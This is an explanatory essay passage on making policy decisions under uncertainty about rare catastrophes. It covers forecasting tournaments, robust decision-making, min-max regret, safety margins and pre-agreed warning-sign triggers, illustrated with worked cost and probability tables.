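In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) reply that their tournaments were never meant to measure extreme risks. Most questions concerned events that the organizers thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. Tetlock and his colleagues concede that their methods probably help less as events become rarer, though nobody has tested where the benefit ends. But preparing for disasters is expensive, and no government can prepare fully for every imaginable threat. Choosing between threats requires some judgment of how likely they are, so better forecasts complement better preparation.

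They illustrate this with hypothetical figures based on results from their tournaments. The false alarm rate is the share of unreal threats that set off a warning.

| Real threats caught | False alarm rate, superforecasters | False alarm rate, ordinary forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

Better forecasters can catch the same share of threats with fewer false alarms, but how many false alarms to tolerate is a question of values. Suppose that ten out of 1,000 possible threats are real. Superforecasters who caught 84% of the real ones would raise 495 false alarms. To catch 99%, they would have to raise 891. The extra 396 false alarms would catch only 1.5 more threats on average, which is worthwhile if missing a threat is more than 264 times as bad as a false alarm. That could easily be true of a global catastrophe, but it would not be true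 of a minor accident. People who hear hundreds of false alarms may also stop listening.

### Choosing what works across many futures

Robust decision-making is designed to avoid relying on a single probability. Lempert and Popper, who began developing it at the research organization RAND in the early 1990s, look for actions that would do reasonably well compared with the alternatives whatever happens. Analysts start with a proposed plan and use computer models to test it under a very large number of assumptions. They then look for what the failures have in common and improve the plan or choose another. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes the aim as improving decisions rather than predictions.

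Climate policy is a common use for decision methods that do not need probabilities, because economists disagree about which models of the economy and the climate are right. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares policies across these models without assigning them probabilities, and finds that accounting for the disagreement favours cutting emissions faster.

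A simple example shows how a decision can be clear even when the risk is not. Suppose a disaster would do $10 trillion of damage, and credible estimates of its chance over the next decade run from 0.01% to 1%, a hundredfold range. Officials can choose a cheap precaution, which costs $100 million and removes a fifth of the risk, or a costly one, which costs $20 billion and removes half. Either is worth its cost if the risk is above

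cost / (share of risk removed × damage).

This gives 0.005% for the cheap precaution and 0.4% for the costly one. The cheap one is therefore worth buying anywhere in the range, and officials don't need to settle the dispute about the risk first. The costly one is worth buying only if the higher estimates are right. (A society that might never recover from the disaster should count the damage as more than $10 trillion, which would lower both figures.)

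The table shows the cost of each choice plus the damage that officials should still expect, in billions of dollars. Regret is the difference between a choice's total and the lowest total at the same level of risk.

| Choice | If the risk is 0.01% | If the risk is 1% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1.0 | 100 | 30 |
| Cheap precaution | 0.9 | 80.1 | 10.1 |
| Costly precaution | 20.5 | 70 | 19.6 |

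*Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of methods in climate economics, describes two rules for choosing without probabilities. The max-min rule is to choose the option with the best worst case, which here is the costly precaution. According to the review, this rule is often too conservative. The min-max regret rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, which here is the cheap precaution.

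Excessive caution can be very wasteful. If the risk is really 0.01%, the costly precaution means spending $20 billion to prevent an expected $0.5 billion of damage. A government that did this for 50 such threats would spend $1 trillion to prevent an expected $25 billion of damage. Restrictions on research can also delay treatments that would have saved lives, a loss that is easy to overlook because nobody knows who would have benefited.

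Both rules still depend on judgments about probability. If one more expert persuaded officials to raise the top of the range from 1% to 1.5%, the largest regret for the cheap precaution would rise to 25.1, and the min-max regret rule would switch to the costly one. Someone has to decide whether that expert's estimate is credible enough to include. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) raises a similar worry that choosing what is good enough across many futures may seem sensible only because people make unstated assumptions about how likely those futures are. The method is still useful for finding options, like the cheap precaution, that are good enough across a wide range of probabilities.

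### Safety margins

Another way to depend less on forecasts is to make society harder to damage. In an introduction to disaster research on the Effective Altruism Forum, Nathaniel Cooke explains that specialists distinguish a hazard, such as an earthquake, from people's exposure and vulnerability to it. A village can strengthen its buildings without knowing when the next earthquake will come. Spare hospital beds help in an epidemic whether the virus came from an animal, an accident or an attack, so planners don't need a separate probability for each cause.

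Buffers and backup systems also give people time to respond when something fails in an unexpected way. But Cooke notes that safety features can increase danger, because they make a system more complicated and can encourage managers to run it faster. Margins also cost money every year, and their size again has to be based on some idea of how bad the worst cases are.

### Agreeing in advance when to act

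Zou and colleagues warn against the "delay fallacy" of postponing a costly precaution until a reliable forecast is available, since prevention is often cheaper early on and the missing information may arrive too late. Officials can compromise by agreeing in advance on what to do if a particular warning sign appears. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) similarly uses robust decision-making to find strategies designed to change over time.

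Suppose officials in the earlier example settle on a risk of 0.2%, too low to justify the $20 billion precaution. They also think a warning sign has a 10% chance of appearing, and that the risk would be 1.1% if it appeared and 0.1% if it didn't. The table shows the value of waiting for the sign, assuming it would appear early enough for the precaution to work.

| Plan | Expected spending | Expected damage prevented |
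|---|---|---|
| Take the costly precaution now | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| Take it only if the sign appears | $2 billion | $5.5 billion |

Acting only on the sign is clearly the better plan. But if the delay meant the precaution could remove less than about 18% of the remaining risk, instead of half, the plan would no longer be worth its cost. Triggers therefore suit dangers that build slowly enough to allow a response. They don't protect against disasters that arrive without the sign, so officials should buy the cheap precaution in any case.

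The agreement should name the measurement, the threshold, the action and the person with authority to take it. Without those details, officials can explain away the sign when it appears, as NASA did each time it accepted a little more damage to the shuttle's O-rings. Officials should also say beforehand how often they expect the precaution to look unnecessary, since in this example disaster would follow the sign only about once in 90 times even if nobody acted.
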